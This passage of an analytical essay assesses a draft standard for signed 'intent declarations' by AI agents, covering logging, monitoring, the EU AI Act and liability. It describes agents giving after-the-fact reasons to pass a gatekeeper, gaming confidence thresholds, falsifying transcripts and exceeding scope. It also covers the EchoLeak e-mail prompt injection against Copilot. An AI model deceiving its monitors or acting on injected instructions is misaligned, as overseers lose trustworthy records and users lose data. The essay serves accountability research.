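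The policy can take parts of the declaration into account. In the previous version, Sato gives examples of a rule that allows payments only when the agent says it is following an instruction, and another that blocks an action after three refusals. But the gatekeeper only has to pass certain fields to the policy check, including the type of reasoning and the level of confidence but not the wording of the goal. The policy check could therefore still fail to distinguish two agents with different goals, which is one of the problems Sato set out to solve.

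### One step by the refund agent

Suppose the refund agent is about to pay £80 to an angry customer who bought the item too long ago and has not sent it back. Its declaration, with some identifiers omitted, might look like this.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Action requested | Issue refund |
| Object | Complaint 4471 |
| Authorisation | The shop's permission for refunds of up to £100 |
| Step in the session | 4 |
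| Goal | "Resolve the complaint within the returns policy" |
| Type of reasoning | Inference |
| Reasons | "The order is within the refund window and the item has come back" |
| Confidence | 0.92 |
| Need for human judgement | None |
| Time | 14:03:22 UTC |

If the policy allows the refund, the gatekeeper adds three more entries, recording that the complaint has moved from open to refunded, that the request succeeded, and that the action matched the declaration.

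This declaration is more useful than an action log alone because it contains two factual claims that finance can check. If the agent read a wrong date in the order database, the first claim may be an honest mistake. If it read the correct date, the stated reason is false and finance should look for another.

The gatekeeper's own comparison, however, would find no mismatch, because it covers only the name of the action, and the agent issued a refund, as it had asked to. The comparison doesn't even include the £80. According to the previous version, a mismatch could reveal a programming error, an attacker who took over the agent after the declaration, or an agent that exploited the delay between declaring and acting. These are worth catching, but Sato overstates the check when he writes that it verifies that the action "matches its declared intent".

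### Other authors for the record

Someone other than the agent could state the purpose. Steinacker and Hayagreevan distinguish purpose from intent. An organisation declares an agent's purpose and attaches it to the agent's digital identity, while intent is inferred as the agent works and applies to a single session. A "purpose path" records every change of purpose over the agent's life, and a "containment constraint" links the declared purpose to decisions about what the agent may do in a session.

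In the refund case, the declared purpose would be to resolve complaints within the returns policy. Monitoring software might infer from a series of generous refunds that the agent was trying to please angry customers. Such monitoring doesn't rely on the agent's own statement, but the software could easily be wrong, as the automated investigators in AuditBench often were.

Steinacker and Hayagreevan consider granularity the open problem with the most immediate consequences for anyone implementing their framework. The right level is hard to choose for the refund agent, because a purpose as broad as "customer service" would cover almost anything it did, while "refund items returned within 30 days" would exclude a goodwill voucher that the manager was happy to give.

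A person can also sign a mandate stating what she has authorised. Sato explains that the person gives the agent this mandate before a session to limit what it may do, whereas the agent sends the declarations he proposes to the gatekeeper at every step. According to Headless Oracle (2026), a site whose author has filed a related draft, a format called Verifiable Intent uses cryptographically signed constraints to authorise agents to act for people.

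Payments are an obvious use. Suppose a customer signs a mandate for an agent to buy running shoes for up to £90, and the agent pays £140. Her bank can check the mandate to see what she wanted. If Alice, whose assistant broke into a server to book a class, had signed an instruction telling it to ask first, she could have used that as evidence in her dispute with the company that supplied the assistant. But a mandate helps little when the agent stays within its limits. If the agent buys an £89 pair because training rewarded it for expensive purchases, it has complied with the mandate, and nobody learns why it chose that pair.

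| Record | Who or what produces it | What it can show |
|---|---|---|
| Declared purpose | The organisation | What the agent is for, and when that changed |
| Signed mandate | The person the agent acts for | What she authorised |
| Intent declaration | The agent, before each action | What the agent said it was doing |
| Inferred intent | Monitoring software, during a session | What the agent's behaviour suggests |

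A declared purpose and a signed mandate both record the purpose an agent was assigned. Inferred intent is an estimate of the goal the agent is actually pursuing. An intent declaration is a claim about that goal made by the system whose conduct is in question.

### What a signature proves

The gatekeeper's signature shows that the agent submitted a particular text before it acted and that nobody has changed the text since, but not that the text is true. Sato accepts this in his section on security, but elsewhere he writes that reconstructed intent is "rebuttable" and that committed intent is not. He is right only about the fact that the agent made the statement. The shop cannot plausibly deny that its agent cited the returns policy, but anyone can still argue that the policy had nothing to do with the refund.

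The signature is still valuable because some of OpenAI's agents falsified parts of their own transcripts. An agent cannot rewrite the log unnoticed if the gatekeeper runs as a separate process and alone holds the signing key. Sato also allows a weaker arrangement, with the gatekeeper running as software inside the agent's own environment, and recommends that deployers using it also submit their records to an outside transparency log. A forum should want this under either arrangement, because the deployer may control the gatekeeper and has an interest in what the log contains.

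In *AI Identity*, Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026) review about 80 sources on how to identify agents and hold them accountable. They list "semantic intent verification" among five gaps that no current technology or regulation closes. A credential can establish which agent is acting, but not what it will do, because the same model can respond differently to the same input. They argue that more engineering alone will not close these gaps. That seems right for Sato's log, since stronger cryptography would make the log harder to forge but would not make its declarations more accurate.

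The log shows that the agent gave its reason before acting, but not that it had the reason before deciding. In Sato's sequence, the agent chooses an action and then declares it, so an agent that has already decided to pay an angry customer could give whatever reason the gatekeeper is likely to accept. That would be a retrospective account in Weick's sense, even though the agent wrote it a second before the payment. Chains of thought can also leave out what determined an answer, but a declaration has the added problem that the agent needs it to get approval.

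Sato's draft makes this worse. When the policy refuses an action, the gatekeeper must tell the agent which fields of its declaration, if different, would have led to approval. In Sato's example, the reply mentions a required confidence of 0.75 or above, although his section on security says that such replies must not reveal thresholds. An agent that had declared 0.6 could try again with 0.8. Sato sensibly wants to stop agents from blindly repeating refused requests, but the reply should suggest other actions rather than changes to the declaration.

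He expects to catch inflated confidence statistically. Over a window of at least ten declarations, the gatekeeper divides the number of refusals and referrals to a person by the number of declarations with a confidence of 0.8 or more, and issues a warning if the result is above 0.4. (One sentence in the draft inverts this fraction, but the log format and the explanation both use this version.) If eight of ten declarations were highly confident and the policy refused four, the result would be 4/8 = 0.5, which would trigger a warning.

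Calibration measures how well the agent predicts the gatekeeper's decisions, not whether those decisions are good. A refund agent might confidently make £80 payments that break the returns policy but stay under its £100 limit. If the gatekeeper checks only the limit, it will approve every payment and the agent will appear perfectly calibrated.

### Comparing reasons with facts and conduct

The gatekeeper could check some reasons before allowing an action. Meng, Namazov and colleagues (2026) argue in *Making Software Meaningful* that users and programmers should share one set of clearly defined actions, and that logs should record those same actions. Each action has conditions that must hold before it can happen. For example, a user can log in only if the name and password match a registered user's. A shop could likewise define a refund to require an order within the refund window and a returned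 item. The £80 payment would then fail whatever the agent was trying to achieve.

Meng and colleagues define accountability as making software's behaviour apparent to the people it concerns and ensuring that it meets their expectations. This leaves out the forum that Bovens requires, but shared definitions would help a forum too. For example, the finance team could read "issue refund" in the log and know which conditions had to hold before the agent could issue one.

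To learn whether the agent formed its reason beforehand or supplied it afterwards, the shop would have to rerun the complaint with one fact changed, such as whether the customer returned the item. Checking the facts of a valid refund is not enough, because they are the same whether the agent paid because of them or because the customer was angry. If the agent refused in the rerun, the return probably affected its decision. If it paid anyway and declared a new reason, it was probably fitting its reasons to a decision it had already made.

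Sato could make such tests easier by adding a field for what would have led the agent to refuse. An entry such as "I would refuse if the item had not come back" is a prediction that later cases could prove wrong.

His own reply to the objection about truth is that an agent that acts against its declaration leaves an inconsistency for auditors to find. This is a good reply if someone compares the declaration with the outcome and not just with the name of the action. In the earlier example, 27 of the 1,000 refunds the agent paid in a month fell outside the policy. If all 27 declarations cited the returns policy, finance would have 27 false statements, and the higher rate of bad refunds among angry customers would suggest that the agent was responding to their anger without declaring it.

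If the agent had declared only the goal "resolve the complaint", finance could not have shown that any of the 1,000 declarations was false. A deployer should therefore reject vague goals, just as an auditor would reject "miscellaneous" as an explanation for a large payment.

Some agents may also declare their goals openly. OpenAI's agents wrote to one another about the scorer and acknowledged that attacking Hugging Face was out of scope. Declarations might have alerted OpenAI's staff to this sooner, but only if someone had read them or a monitor had searched them. Knight Capital's staff generally did not read the e-mails that named the function behind the firm's losses.

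### What else investigators need

A declaration is a small part of what an investigation requires. In *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) trace incidents to three kinds of cause. System factors come from an agent's training and design, and contextual factors from its task, tools and information. Cognitive errors are failures to notice something, understand it, choose well or carry out the choice. The term describes flaws in behaviour and does not assume that an agent thinks as people do. The paper also sets out what developers and deployers should keep so that investigators can tell these causes apart.

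| Information | What it could reveal about a bad refund |
|---|---|
| Activity logs, with the inputs and outputs of every component | What the customer wrote, what the manager had instructed and how the agent reasoned |
| System documentation, including model versions and changes | Whether the developer had recently retrained the agent on ratings |
| Records of tools, including their replies, errors and condition before and after use | Which purchase date the order database gave the agent |

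Sato's log would contain little of this. It might show that the agent claimed the order was recent enough, but investigators would need the database's reply to tell whether the claim had any basis. They would also need the same model version and settings to rerun the case. In serious cases, Ezell and colleagues want developers to give investigators secure access to the model.

Ezell and colleagues also recommend that developers keep a description of what the agent was probably trying to achieve each time it used a tool. An intent declaration could serve as a first draft of that description, though investigators should treat it like a chain of thought and write down their own hypotheses before reading it.

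The main example is EchoLeak, a weakness in Microsoft 365 Copilot that Microsoft fixed after researchers reported it. An attacker could send an e-mail with hidden instructions that led Copilot to reveal confidential data. It is not publicly known whether Copilot mistook the instructions for a request from its user, or recognised them as malicious and complied anyway. Under Sato's rules, an agent that says it is following an instruction must identify the source. A declaration that named the user would support the first explanation, though investigators would still need the e-mail and Copilot's reasoning to test it.

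### The claim about Article 12

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires automatic logs of high-risk systems, and Sato calls the declaration "the technical specification that satisfies this requirement". That claim goes too far, because Article 12 does not require a log to state a goal or a reason. A system could comply without any intent declarations, and one that logged them could still omit events that the Article covers. Sato's format could form part of a compliant log, and its record of refused actions would be a useful addition.

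Sato was more careful in the previous version, where he wrote that the document "makes no representation that conforming implementations satisfy any regulatory requirement". He also considered the weakest arrangement, which has no outside transparency log, insufficient for high-risk systems. Version 05 has no such disclaimer in its section on the Act. It also matches its levels of security to "Article 9 risk classifications" and requires high-risk systems to use secure hardware where it is available. But Article 9 requires providers to have a risk-management system. It does not classify systems by risk or prescribe hardware, so a deployer should get legal advice from a source other than the draft.

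### Cost, privacy and retention

The refund agent takes about five steps to handle a case. If each step produces four log entries, 1,000 refunds a month produce 20,000 entries. Storing that much text is cheap. Writing 5,000 declarations and waiting for the gatekeeper each time is probably a bigger burden.

Sato argues that his system would reduce computing use because agents would repeat refused actions less often, but he gives no measurements. He also offers a shorter declaration that leaves out the goal, the reasons and the confidence. The shop could use the shorter version for lookups and require the full one for payments, where the shop is most likely to need an explanation.

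Sato forbids personal data in the goal and the reasons. The gatekeeper can search for e-mail addresses and phone numbers, but he admits that it cannot guarantee catching everything. The rule could also make declarations less informative. "The customer is furious and may leave a bad rating" describes an identifiable person once someone links it to the complaint, so an agent that followed the rule strictly would have to omit the detail finance most wants.

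A log that nobody can alter also conflicts with a person's right to have data erased. The draft's previous version points to cryptographic erasure, in which the data is encrypted and the key is later destroyed. This protects the customer, but it also prevents investigators from reading the entry. Deployers can also hide individual declarations from ordinary auditors by changing one setting, but they must document the restriction, and approved external auditors can still see the entry.

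Intent declarations are of limited use if the records needed to check them are deleted first. Ezell and colleagues report that Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years when it detected a violation of its usage policies. Anthropic and OpenAI also offered some customers agreements under which the companies stored nothing by default. If finance discovers a bad refund after three months, it might still have the agent's declaration but no transcript to compare it with. Ezell and colleagues suggest keeping full logs for a standard period and extending that period if an investigation is needed. They would also keep logs longer where incidents are more likely or more serious, such as when an agent can make purchases.

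### Lower liability for deployers that keep records

A deployer that keeps good records creates evidence that others could use against it. Ezell and colleagues note that developers have poor incentives to share some of their findings, and deployers face a similar problem. A legislature could respond with a safe harbour, a rule that reduces liability for companies that log what their agents do and promptly disclose it after an incident.

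The reduction should apply to fines and other penalties, not to compensation. If Alice's assistant breaks into a cloud provider's servers, the people whose data leaked have lost just as much whether or not the company behind the assistant kept a log. The disclosure would still help them, because without it they would struggle to prove what went wrong.

The conditions matter more than the size of the reduction. If a company could qualify just by storing declarations, it would have an incentive to let its agent write "Resolve the complaint within the returns policy" 5,000 times a month. A better rule would require records that let an outsider test the declarations, including the agent's inputs, its model version and the replies from its tools. The company should also lose the protection if its own log had already shown the problem and it let the agent continue.

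A court could get some of the same benefit without a safe harbour by drawing an unfavourable conclusion when a deployer cannot produce records it should have kept. This would be harsh on a small shop whose developer had deleted the transcripts, unless the shop's contract gave it a right to copies.
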